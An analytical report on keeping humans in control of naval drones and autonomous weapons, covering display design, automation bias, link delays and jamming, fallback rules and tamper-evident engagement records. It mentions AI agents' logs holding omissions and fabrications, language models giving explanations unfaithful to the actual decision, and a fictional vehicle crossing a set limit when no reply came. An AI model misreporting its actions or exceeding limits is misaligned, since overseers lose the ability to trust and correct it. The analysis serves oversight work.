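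The benefit did not carry over to an agent that ran the whole plant and had its activities shown on separate screens. With this setup, operators noticed fewer faults and checked the system's information less often. Because both the automation and the display had changed, it is hard to tell which change mattered more. Still, the reasons for a drone's actions probably belong beside its symbol on the map, where the operator is already looking.

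Combat could change these results in either direction. Trained crews know their equipment and should notice more than students do, but a tired crew under fire will read less, and an enemy may arrange decoys so that the software's reasons look convincing. The finding that showing the software's reasons helps people catch mistakes seems likely to hold, though the exact percentages probably won't. The finding that fuller displays take no extra effort is the least safe to assume.

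The review's search ended in January 2021, so it does not cover displays that use today's language models to explain a drone's behaviour. These models can write a fluent explanation that does not match how the drone's software reached its decision. Mercado's participants never encountered false explanations, and an experiment that included some would be useful.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice worth following.

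*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults from the general public in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

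The estimated chance that people would switch after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for those with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The measure of background combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make officers trust it more, and further training could then make them more careful.

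However, the curve counts switches to a right answer the same as switches to a wrong one, so it does not measure mistakes directly. Many participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. There are also few people at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly.

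For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent.

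Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the paper's statistical model predicts that about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public would follow it. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers called the AI extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they said it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

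These results are encouraging, but they do not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against the other group's 52 per cent, although the statistical model adjusts for this. They also knew more about AI and took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

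Rejecting a system's good advice can be deadly. By one account, the Aegis system on the cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot the aircraft down. A display that only encouraged doubt would make such mistakes more likely.

Neither experiment tested errors of omission, such as software failing to flag a boat. These errors may matter more to someone watching several drones, because the operator has no recommendation to question. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A good classifier could therefore leave its operators less prepared for its rare mistakes. Navies could insert known errors into exercises so that crews practice catching them, as long as nobody could confuse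 an exercise with a real engagement.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applies this kind of evidence to autonomous weapons. It concludes that an interface is an effective means of control only if it is highly usable and its operators are adequately trained. Both conditions become harder to meet as weapons use more AI. This is especially true of systems that keep learning after deployment, because an operator's understanding of the weapon can go out of date.

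Puscas supports building explanations into interfaces but warns that they add complexity, which can weaken human control. Wright's convoy experiment is a small example of this problem. Puscas's study draws on existing research and interviews with eight experts, including Endsley, rather than on new experiments.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Explanations take time to read, which limits how many drones an operator can supervise. Researchers estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based on how long a robot can work without attention:

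FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a drone alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long each interaction takes. If NT is 120 seconds and IT is 20, the operator can deal with six other drones before the first needs attention again, so one operator can manage 120/20 + 1 = 7 drones. If reading explanations doubles IT to 40 seconds, that number falls to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

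Doubling is a pessimistic assumption, because Mercado's participants decided just as quickly with the fuller displays. But in another experiment that DST Group reviews, people directing a team of soldiers and a robot spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more information.

An operator who supervises as many drones as the fan-out formula allows has no spare time. Suppose two operators on the frigate supervise four drones each. With interactions of 20 seconds, each operator is busy for 80 seconds of every 140. With interactions of 40 seconds, they are busy all the time and have no time to consider whether something looks odd. A navy that wants oversight as well as control should therefore plan for fewer drones than the formula allows.

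The formula also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- All the drones have the same neglect and interaction times.
- They work independently, so that one drone's problem does not affect another.
- They need attention one after another, never at the same moment.
- The operator loses no time in switching between them.
- There are no false alarms. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, single this out as one of the measure's ideal conditions.

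Small departures from these assumptions make a large difference. If each interaction also includes ten seconds for the operator to remember what the drone was doing, the number of drones one operator can manage falls from seven to five. If all seven drones need help at once, perhaps because they have all met the same enemy boats, the last one waits for six interactions of 20 seconds. That is two minutes, and the drone and helicopter in the earlier example were 100 seconds from a collision.

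*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) questions the concept of neglect time by separating how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. Suppose drones can manage alone for 120 seconds, but the operator doesn't trust them and checks each one every 60 seconds. If each interaction takes 20 seconds, the operator can supervise only 60/20 + 1 = 4 drones. An operator who overestimates how long the drones can manage alone leaves them unattended when they need help.

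A good explanation might therefore make up for the time it takes to read. If it doubled each check to 40 seconds but gave the operator enough confidence to wait the full 120 seconds between checks, the operator could still supervise four drones. A forecast of when each drone will next need attention could help more, because it would take little time to read and would correct the operator's estimate directly.

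### Who controls the filter

The simplest way to ensure that operators have the data they need would be to show them everything. Designers cannot predict which detail will expose a mistake, and the Tornado's loss shows how dangerous a missing detail can be. A filter also relies on rules about what counts as unusual, and an enemy who learns those rules can try to avoid being flagged.

But operators could not read everything. If each of eight drones reported 12 values and an operator took one second to read each, reading all 96 once would take more than a minute and a half. The boat would travel about 1.4 kilometres in that time. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes operators who had to compare a drone's health readings with the manufacturer's checklist by hand while flying the mission, which was slow and prone to error. The researchers tested a version with orange and red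 fault indicators instead. These indicators filter the readings, but oversight loses little if the thresholds are right.

A sensible compromise is to give operators access to all the data but display only part of it. But people under time pressure rarely look for more than they are shown. Chen and colleagues also warn that values in a pop-up menu add to workload, because the operator has to remember them once the menu closes. Whoever chooses the default view therefore has considerable influence over the operator's decision.

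Several parties could make that choice, and all of them may have reasons to hide too much. A supplier may want to suppress false alarms that make its product look bad. A tired operator may mute a warning that keeps going off. B may filter its drones' reports to protect its secrets, and the frigate's commander may want an uncluttered map.

Dividing control of the filter would be safer. Before the patrol, the commander could approve a short list of things that nobody may hide, such as a drone leaving its area, a change of mode, or conflicting sensor readings about a boat. Operators could add to the display and rearrange it but not remove anything on the list. Suppliers would need approval before changing any threshold in an update. The display should also show how many contacts the filter is hiding and under which rule.

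The crew could check the filter by having a second officer review a random sample of the contacts it hides. Suppose the filter hides 200 contacts a night, one in 20 of them wrongly. An officer who reviews ten a night will find a mistake about every second night. That is too slow to catch a particular boat, but it would reveal a badly set filter within a week or so without adding to the operator's work.

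Software could also adjust the filter by monitoring the operator. DST Group describes a model by Lyons in which a robot detects that its operator is tired or distressed and recommends more autonomy, or takes control if the operator's condition makes the situation unsafe. This might work well for a drone that only needs to avoid a hillside, but it would give an armed drone more authority just when the operator was least able to supervise it. It would be better to pass some of the drones to another operator or have them hold position.

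## Oversight when the link is slow, jammed or lost

An operator who correctly doubts a target still has to get an order to the weapon before it fires. Whether the order arrives in time depends on the link between the operator and the weapon, which an enemy has good reason to attack.

### The time left for a veto

Suppose an uncrewed boat ahead of the frigate carries a missile launcher that fires unless an operator stops it. Its radar detects a target 12 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second. To give the operator as long as possible, the launcher waits until the target is 5 kilometres away, the closest it can be left before engaging. The target covers the 7 kilometres in 7,000 ÷ 300 = 23.3 seconds.

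Sensing takes 4 seconds, the frigate's display takes 1 second to show the target, and the operator takes 10 seconds to decide. If the link takes 2 seconds in each direction, the whole process takes 4 + 2 + 1 + 10 + 2 = 19 seconds, so a veto arrives with 4.3 seconds to spare. If the link takes 5 seconds in each direction, the total is 25 seconds and the veto arrives 1.7 seconds too late.

| Event | Link of 2 seconds each way | Link of 5 seconds each way |
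|---|---|---|
| Operator sees the target | 7 s, target at 9.9 km | 10 s, target at 9.0 km |
| Operator decides to veto | 17 s, target at 6.9 km | 20 s, target at 6.0 km |
| Veto reaches the launcher | 19 s, target at 6.3 km | 25 s, target at 4.5 km |
| Launcher fires unless vetoed | 23.3 s, target at 5.0 km | 23.3 s, target at 5.0 km |

The longest delay that still works is about 4.2 seconds each way. Even with the faster link, an operator who is still unsure after ten seconds has little time to check another camera image from the boat. The request and reply would take 4 seconds, leaving 0.3 seconds to look at the image before the operator has to send the veto.

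A countdown on the display should therefore end at the last moment when a veto can still arrive in time. Over the slower link, that is 18.3 seconds after detection. A countdown to the launch would still show 3.3 seconds when the operator decides at 20 seconds, but a veto sent then would arrive too late.

*Warfare* (2026) asks whether an on-off switch is enough to put a sentry gun "on the loop", and notes that people monitor and react far more slowly than machines. In the example, the answer depends on the link delay. The operator supervises the launcher when the delay is 2 seconds but is effectively out of the loop when it is 5 seconds, although nobody has changed the launcher's mode. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly warns that systems designed for human control may act autonomously in practice.

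Requiring approval instead of allowing a veto would not solve the problem, because a late approval would let the target through to the ship. Making the operator decide in 8 seconds would save just enough time, but it would shorten the only step in which a person thinks. Detecting the target a little over 500 metres further out would gain the same time without rushing the operator.

### What to send over a narrow link

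A link can also have too little capacity. If each of the frigate's eight drones sends video at 3 megabits per second, the ship needs 24 megabits per second. If each drone sends a 500-byte status report every second, the eight reports together need only 32,000 bits per second, or 0.032 megabits per second. A link of 2 megabits per second cannot carry even one video feed, but it can carry all the status reports using less than 2 per cent of its capacity.

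A sensible order of priority would be:

1. Stop orders and other urgent commands, with the drones' confirmations.
2. Status reports, including position, mode and any limit the drone is close to.
3. New contacts, and what each drone will do about them if nobody objects.
4. Still images of contacts, cropped to the part that matters.
5. Video from one drone at a time, at reduced quality.

Giving orders priority does not help if they have to wait for the radio to finish sending another message. A 500-kilobyte photograph is 4 megabits, so it takes up the whole link for two seconds. The radio should split photographs into small packets so that it can send a stop order between them.

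Part of the link should be reserved for still images. Status reports can show that a drone has left its area, but not whether the "fast attack craft" it is following is really a fishing boat. If drones send images only of things their software has flagged, the operator will never see what the software missed. Each drone could also send one 100-kilobyte image a minute, chosen at random, using about 5 per cent of the link's capacity. If the link becomes too poor for any images, the commander should narrow what the drones may do rather than approve attacks from the software's labels alone.

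### How jamming has changed drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine partly supports putting video last. Many of the small attack drones used there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes video transmission as an acute weakness for both sides, while interference with control links has not stopped Ukraine from using small drones. A navy that relies on video for oversight should therefore expect to lose the video early.

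One response to jamming is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. This is the best solution for oversight because the operator can still see the drone's video and call off the attack, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Another response is to let the drone finish the attack alone. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, describes a Ukrainian guidance module, TFL-1, that can continue the attack if the data link fails after a person has chosen the target. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones can lock on without a live connection to a pilot. The newsletter Trench Art quotes a former drone operator who found standard FPV drones "highly susceptible" to jamming, and it argues that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem.

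A drone that locks on to its target can finish the attack without a link, which solves the pilot's problem but leaves a gap in oversight. If a drone flying at 30 metres per second locks on from one kilometre away and then loses its link, nobody can call it off for the last 33 seconds. This is comparable to an artillery shell, which nobody can recall after firing. The gap is much larger when software also searches for the target.

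Russia is also developing drones that need no link. In July 2026 a Ukrainian regional official, Ivan Fedorov, announced the first confirmed interception of an autonomous version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) explains that the standard version normally needs an operator and a radio link, both of which Ukraine's jammers and detectors can target. Jamming gives each side a reason to remove the connection its own operators would need to stop an attack.

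### The naval drone at Constanța

On 5 June 2026 a naval drone exploded near an oil terminal in the Romanian Black Sea port of Constanța. Ukraine's navy said Russian jamming had made it lose control of the drone, which then drifted towards the coast, according to MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026). Russia's embassy denied any involvement. A month later, Romania's defence ministry said Ukraine had confirmed losing control of four naval drones the day before the explosion, according to Popescu's *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (2026).

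Associated Press' *A maritime drone explodes at a Romanian Black Sea port* (2026) reports that the Romanian authorities had secured and isolated the area before the drone exploded, about four hours after they learned of it. Nobody was hurt. Ukraine's navy said it had warned Romania. With the control link gone, oversight depended on people warning one another by other means. A navy should therefore agree on emergency contacts with neighbouring countries before it launches drones that could drift into their waters.

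The ministry described the explosion as a self-detonation. Whatever triggered it, a fallback that ignores the machine's position can make an accident worse. For example, a self-destruct timer that is sensible in open water can be dangerous beside an oil terminal.

### What a machine should do when its link fails

Someone has to decide before the mission what the machine will do if it loses the link, and how long it will wait before doing it. If a drone turns for home after two seconds without a signal, even brief dropouts can make it abandon its task, but if it waits a minute while flying at 30 metres per second, it will travel 1.8 kilometres without supervision.

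Returning to base is the usual choice for an unarmed drone, but it depends on navigation, which an enemy may also be jamming. The route home may cross airspace that has become dangerous since take-off. Holding position avoids that risk and makes the drone easier to find, but it uses fuel and makes the drone an easier target. A boat without power or navigation cannot reliably return to base or hold position.

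An enemy who learns the fallback can trigger it by jamming. If all the frigate's drones return when they lose their links, one jammer can end their surveillance of the strait. The commander could have some drones return while others keep searching a smaller area and store what they see. Continuing without a link is reasonable for drones that carry only cameras, but much riskier for armed ones.

Limits on area, time and targets still work when every link has failed, as long as the machine stores them and can check its own compliance. They need a margin for error. If a drone's position could be wrong by 2 kilometres, its software should stop it at least 2 kilometres short of the boundary. The limits can also become stricter when the link fails. A weapon might be allowed to complete an attack on a target that an operator has chosen, but not to choose another. This would be much like the rule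 dropped from the American directive in 2023.

A local operator can sometimes replace the distant one. The frigate's helicopter crew, for example, could carry a short-range radio that tells a nearby drone to hold or return. They would have a faster link and could see the drone, though they might not know why it was there. The radio should not be able to assign targets or release weapons, because an enemy could steal it.

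### Out of contact underwater

Underwater vehicles can be out of contact even when no enemy is interfering. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a submerged vehicle usually has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. A message to a vehicle 15 kilometres away takes 10 seconds, and the reply takes another 10. Acoustic links can also have very low data rates. At 1,000 bits per second, a single 500-byte status report takes 4 seconds to send. Transmitting also risks revealing the vehicle's position.

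An underwater vehicle may work alone and report when it surfaces. At 2 knots, it can travel about 44 kilometres in 12 hours. An operator can use its report to correct the next leg of the mission, but not to prevent what has already happened. When it surfaces, the vehicle should first send its position, any limit it has crossed and any fault, because it may have to dive before it can send the rest.

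Well-documented incidents involving underwater vehicles are hard to find. In the Baltic trial of 2025, underwater vehicles sent positions and contacts to NATO, but the published results do not show how operators coped with long periods without communication. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives hypothetical examples, such as vehicles that damage a protected reef or stray into another country's waters.

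Devitt also describes a real surface vessel, the Australian Bluebottle, which patrols on its own and switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. An underwater vehicle would often have to surface before switching to remote operation, so it needs more detailed instructions before it leaves.

Devitt proposes putting these instructions in an "advance control directive", which would govern an autonomous system for a specified period when people cannot communicate with it or intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to state which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. Devitt suggests nine items for the directive, and the table applies seven of them to an underwater vehicle searching the strait.

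| Part of the directive | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Speed 2 knots; battery for 60 hours; sonar and camera |
| Conditions of use | Depths of 30 to 200 metres; weak currents |
| Authorised missions | Photograph cables; touch nothing |
| Commander's goals and risk preferences | Lose the vehicle rather than enter foreign waters |
| Responsibilities | Commander: search area. Maker: navigation software |
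| Damaged vehicle | Surface, stop the motor and transmit position |
| Records | Each change of course and its cause, for delivery when contact resumes |

The other two contents are the applicable legal and governance rules and the safety procedures.

Commanders and experts would prepare a directive in simulation. They would slow down a fast engagement to examine each decision and speed up a long patrol so that people could stay attentive. This is a sensible way to find gaps in the instructions, but it is still a proposal, and Devitt notes that Australia, used as a case study, has not committed to it.

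### Command in place of control

Some researchers think that real-time control is the wrong goal. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use "meaningful human control" for a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene in its actions. They want to replace it with "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to carry out the mission. This follows "mission command", NATO's general approach to commanding people. Devitt's directives would authorise actions in more detail, whereas Hepworth and colleagues leave more of the method to the machine. Their argument has four main premises:

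1. Constant observation and immediate intervention give an enemy more to attack, especially if they depend on a persistent, high-capacity link.
2. Direct human control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful.
3. Armed forces assign responsibility through command, and let subordinates decide how to carry out a mission.
4. A machine can follow a commander's intent within set limits.

Evidence from Ukraine strongly supports the first premise. A video feed can also give information to the enemy. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a feed that Russian forces intercepted, which revealed how a Ukrainian drone locks onto its target. But oversight does not always need video. In the earlier example, status reports needed 1/750 of the capacity of video, and drones can send them in short bursts. An enemy can also still deceive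 a machine that has no link. Devitt imagines an enemy using cardboard wheels to make a classifier wrongly identify an object as a truck.

The premise about speed is correct for the launcher with a 5-second link, but much weaker for a drone that follows a boat for half an hour or an underwater vehicle moving at walking pace. Commanders could accept preset limits for the fastest decisions and keep live control of the slower ones.

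The third premise describes military practice fairly well. A company commander cannot watch every soldier but remains responsible for the orders. However, a soldier can recognise a situation the orders did not cover, and can answer for a bad decision afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines, but they think a commander's confidence in the machine can be enough. If so, that confidence has to come from tests, because the machine cannot share the responsibility.

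The premise that a machine can follow intent has the least evidence. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to send a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails because it has entered an area without communications. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves partway through.

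The vehicle's action was sensible in this case, since the casualty was stable and stopping would have delayed surgery. But the vehicle followed a rule that let it exceed a limit when it received no reply. A weapon with the same rule could leave its search area and attack whenever jamming blocked its request for permission. Under the American directive, a weapon in that position must end the engagement unless it obtains operator input.

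Orders to machines should therefore separate hard limits, which a vehicle must never cross, from reporting thresholds, which it may cross if nobody answers. In the story, 5 per cent was reasonable as a reporting threshold, but the boundary of an attack area should always be a hard limit.

Hepworth and colleagues also use their story to revise an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines. The story illustrates their view, but it is not evidence that real machines will behave as well as the fictional one. They acknowledge that command still depends on a link, and list "communication, communication, and communication" among its requirements.

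### What prior limits cannot foresee

Wood (2026), a philosopher, goes further and argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon they cannot contact at all. Wood distinguishes between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for an attack, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, control depends on people setting the rules and understanding the weapon well enough to foresee its effects. Requiring live control over every attack would rule out some existing missile defences, which have to act too quickly for a person to control them live.

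Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm vehicles. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. They could also choose which sensors must agree before it attacks, and set it to deactivate after an hour. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because their behaviour may no longer match what their users understood.

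Critics object that these weapons cannot adjust to morally relevant features of the scene, such as a bulldozer that might have arrived at night because an attack has just buried people under rubble. Wood replies that the law does not require a weapon to respond to moral reasons, and that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight. The people who launch the weapon are responsible for choosing conditions in which the remaining risk is acceptable.

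The reply is convincing for short flights but gets weaker the longer a weapon is active. If a civilian heavy vehicle enters the area at random about once every ten hours, the chance that at least one arrives is about 3 per cent in 20 minutes, 10 per cent in an hour and 70 per cent in 12 hours. A person who fires a bullet usually saw the scene a moment earlier, whereas a person who launches a 12-hour mission may have last seen the area half a day before the weapon strikes. Wood agrees that greater distance and longer delays call for more extensive precautions.

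Experience with advance care directives in medicine is another reason for caution. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that these directives often fail to improve important outcomes, because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations cannot cover every possibility. Devitt answers that autonomous systems, unlike patients, can be restricted to functions that people can plan for. That is plausible for a vehicle that only photographs cables. Even then, someone writing a surveillance directive could easily forget to consider a question Devitt raises, which is whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded ship.

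The International Committee of the Red Cross calls for effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. A weapon that operators cannot reach does not meet that demand, however carefully people set its limits. One compromise is to let a weapon attack only if it has received a message within, say, the past minute confirming that the area is still clear. Jamming would then stop the attack, which is usually the safer failure for a weapon searching for targets ashore. Stopping could be fatal for a ship defending itself against missiles, so ship defences would need different rules and much tighter limits on what they may shoot at.

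### Testing the override on the real link

A laboratory test of the launcher might use a cable with a delay of 0.05 seconds in each direction. The veto would arrive with 8.2 seconds to spare, and the launcher would pass. At sea, with a delay of 5 seconds in each direction, the veto would arrive 1.7 seconds too late, even with the same launcher, software and operator. The test has to include the radios, relays, distances and jamming that the crew can expect.

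Average delays can hide failures. If the link takes 2 seconds in nine tests and 5 seconds in the tenth, the average is 2.3 seconds, well below the limit of 4.2, but one veto in ten arrives too late. Testers should therefore record every result and repeat the test many times. Even if no veto is late in 100 tests, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

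The test should also run while the link is carrying its normal traffic, since a stop order that would arrive quickly on an empty network might have to wait while a photograph is sent. Timing should begin when the sensor detects the target and end when the machine has changed its behaviour. The test should include an operator who is also watching other drones, because the 10 seconds for a decision may become 15.

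Some failures appear only when messages get lost. Suppose a stop order reaches a drone but the confirmation does not come back, so the operator presses the button again. If the button always sends "stop", the repeated order is harmless, but if it switches between stop and go, the second press restarts the drone. Testers should block each direction of the control link separately, then block the whole link and satellite navigation together.

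Simulation can cover more combinations of faults than a trial at sea. Devitt describes a tool for a military wargame that delays messages, corrupts data and makes sensors inaccurate. In those conditions, subordinates may carry out orders that do not match the commander's intent. The tool needed more development before anyone could validate it, and a simulated link can be no more accurate than the measurements it is based on.

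*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), from the Munich research institute fortiss, argues that networking methods proven in civilian industry need further testing where an enemy disrupts or denies the connection. It proposes a similar progression from controlled tests to real conditions, with pilots of jamming-resistant links in 2026 and 2027 and trials with real operators by 2030.

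Crews already using drones cannot wait for those results. At the start of each patrol, the frigate's crew could send a stop order to every drone over the link they will use on patrol, time each response, and shorten the list of permitted tasks for any drone that responds too slowly.

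## Records that let people check what a system did

Suppose the launcher on the uncrewed boat classifies a friendly jet as a missile at 02:40:00, while the boat is using the slower, 5-second link to the frigate. The operator presses the veto at 02:40:20, but the signal arrives after the launcher has fired.

The launcher's own log would contain a detection, a classification, a launch and a veto that came 1.7 seconds too late. An investigator with only that log might blame a slow operator. The frigate's log would show that the operator decided 3.3 seconds before the launch and that the link was too slow. If the link had failed completely, the launcher's log would look the same whether or not the operator had pressed the veto.

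A log of machine outputs cannot show whether oversight worked. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes a similar weakness in drone systems that sort casualties after a disaster. Their logs show that an operator accepted a category, but not how uncertain the system's classification was or what information the operator had. As a result, the operator tends to get the blame for mistakes.

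### What an engagement record should contain

A useful record puts the machine's side and the person's side of an engagement together. The table shows one for this launch.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Reference to the radar data stored on the boat |
| Software and model | Launcher software 4.2; classifier 7.1 |
| Mode | Fires unless vetoed |
| Limits in force | Patrol area 3, until 06:00; hold fire until target is 5 km away |
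| Output and confidence | "Anti-ship missile", 80 per cent, no second sensor |
| Shown to the operator | 02:40:10: missile symbol, no confidence figure, countdown to launch |
| Human action | 02:40:20: veto |
| Link state | 5 seconds each way |
| Outcome | 02:40:23.3: launch. 02:40:25: veto received. Friendly jet hit |

The record points to two faults in the display. The launcher's confidence score was only 80 per cent, but the operator never saw that figure. The countdown ran to the launch instead of to the last moment when a veto could arrive in time. For an attack that combines several allies' systems, the record should also include the national threshold that applied.

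The field for what the operator saw is easy to forget, but filling it takes fairly little effort. The station can save the data it sent to the screen, along with the display's version and settings, so that reviewers can recreate the picture later. The record should include alerts the operator dismissed and contacts the filter hid.

*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a black box that stores everything a drone's sensors collect, along with the time, the origin and the action the drone took in response. Ten hours of video at 3 megabits per second comes to 13.5 gigabytes, which fits easily on a drone but would take 15 hours to send over a link of 2 megabits per second. The record sent during flight should therefore contain a reference to the video, which stays on board until the drone returns.

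Navies also need records of recommended attacks that did not happen. Suppose software wrongly recommends 40 attacks in a year and operators reject 30 of them. If the navy records only the attacks carried out, it will see ten mistakes and no sign that people caught the other 30.

Most of this record-keeping is optional for now. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends that drones keep tamper-evident logs of what they perceive, decide and do. It notes that car makers must meet traceability requirements for vehicle software, but that there are no equivalent requirements for robots and drones.

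### Keeping the record intact and complete

People who fear blame may want to change a log, and a common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, each entry's hash covers its number, its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and recalculating that hash breaks the link to entry 41.

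Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards. An outside party can expose this only if it already holds a copy of a later hash. The frigate could send its latest hash, which is only 32 bytes, to B's headquarters every minute.

A hash chain can be intact even if the log it covers is incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the records of AI agents. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another tamper-evident system and states that the system does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

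Zhao's solution is a second record that the audited system cannot write to. On the patrol, the frigate's radar could provide one. If the launcher's log lists three launches but the radar tracked four missiles leaving the boat, the log is missing an entry. Aircraft recorders are similarly independent of the crew. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), people trust them because the crew neither builds them nor controls who opens them.

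Zhao also recommends deciding beforehand which records would settle a claim. Take the claim that an operator approved every launch in June from a launcher that needs permission to fire. One launch with no recorded approval disproves it if the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim is harder because it requires evidence that no launch is missing from the records. If a storage fault destroyed part of the approval log, it may be impossible to tell whether the claim is true.

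The action the operator approved also has to match the one the system carried out. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the two as a threat to reliable evidence. A log entry that reads "approved" is of little use if the operator approved an attack on contact 7 and the weapon hit contact 8.

### Transfer, retention and review

The drone should send the short record while the link works and deliver the bulky data after it lands. If the drone crashes, at least the short record survives. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommended practices developed with 49 specialists, notes that a black box could be a connection to remote storage instead of a physical device. Jamming would cut that connection, so a military drone also needs storage on board. The drone should delete its copy only after the ship has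 checked the transferred data against the hashes.

Storing everything forever would be expensive and would give spies more to steal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs them. The frigate might keep routine video for 90 days and engagement records for many years, since an allegation can surface long after a patrol. The design in *aiAuthZ* can erase the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping the chain valid. After erasure, the chain would still prove that someone made a decision, but nobody could use it to check whether the decision was reasonable.

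Someone also has to read the records regularly, because reviewers who open them only after a disaster may find that a field has been empty for months. Reviewers could catch this early by checking a few randomly chosen engagements each month, including vetoed ones.

### How a two-second clock error changes the story

STANAG 4586 keeps the clock in a drone's vehicle-specific module within about ten milliseconds of its control station's, but it doesn't synchronise the clocks on two allies' ships. Suppose ship B alerts ship C that a suspected attack craft is a fishing boat, and C's munition strikes the boat one second later. If B's clock is right and C's is two seconds slow, C's record of the strike will be timestamped one second before B's record of the alert.

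| Event | True time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| B sends the alert | 02:20:00 | 02:20:00 (B's log) |
| C's munition strikes | 02:20:01 | 02:19:59 (C's log) |

Anyone who merges the logs will see the strike one second before the alert and conclude that B's warning came too late. If C's clock were two seconds fast instead, a strike at 02:19:59 would appear in the log at 02:20:01, and C's crew would seem to have ignored B's warning even though B had not yet sent it.

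Even with perfect clocks, the times of sending and striking would not be enough to show whether C's crew saw the alert before the munition struck, because the alert takes time to reach them. C's ship should use a single clock to record when the alert arrived, when it appeared on the screen and when the munition struck. Even if that clock is two seconds slow, the record will show these events in the right order.

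To compare logs from different ships, investigators need to know the difference between the clocks. The ships can measure it by exchanging messages. Say B sends a time check at 10.0 seconds by its own clock. C receives it at 8.5 and replies at 8.6 by C's clock, and B gets the reply at 11.1. C's clock differs from B's by

((8.5 − 10.0) + (8.6 − 11.1)) / 2 = −2.0 seconds

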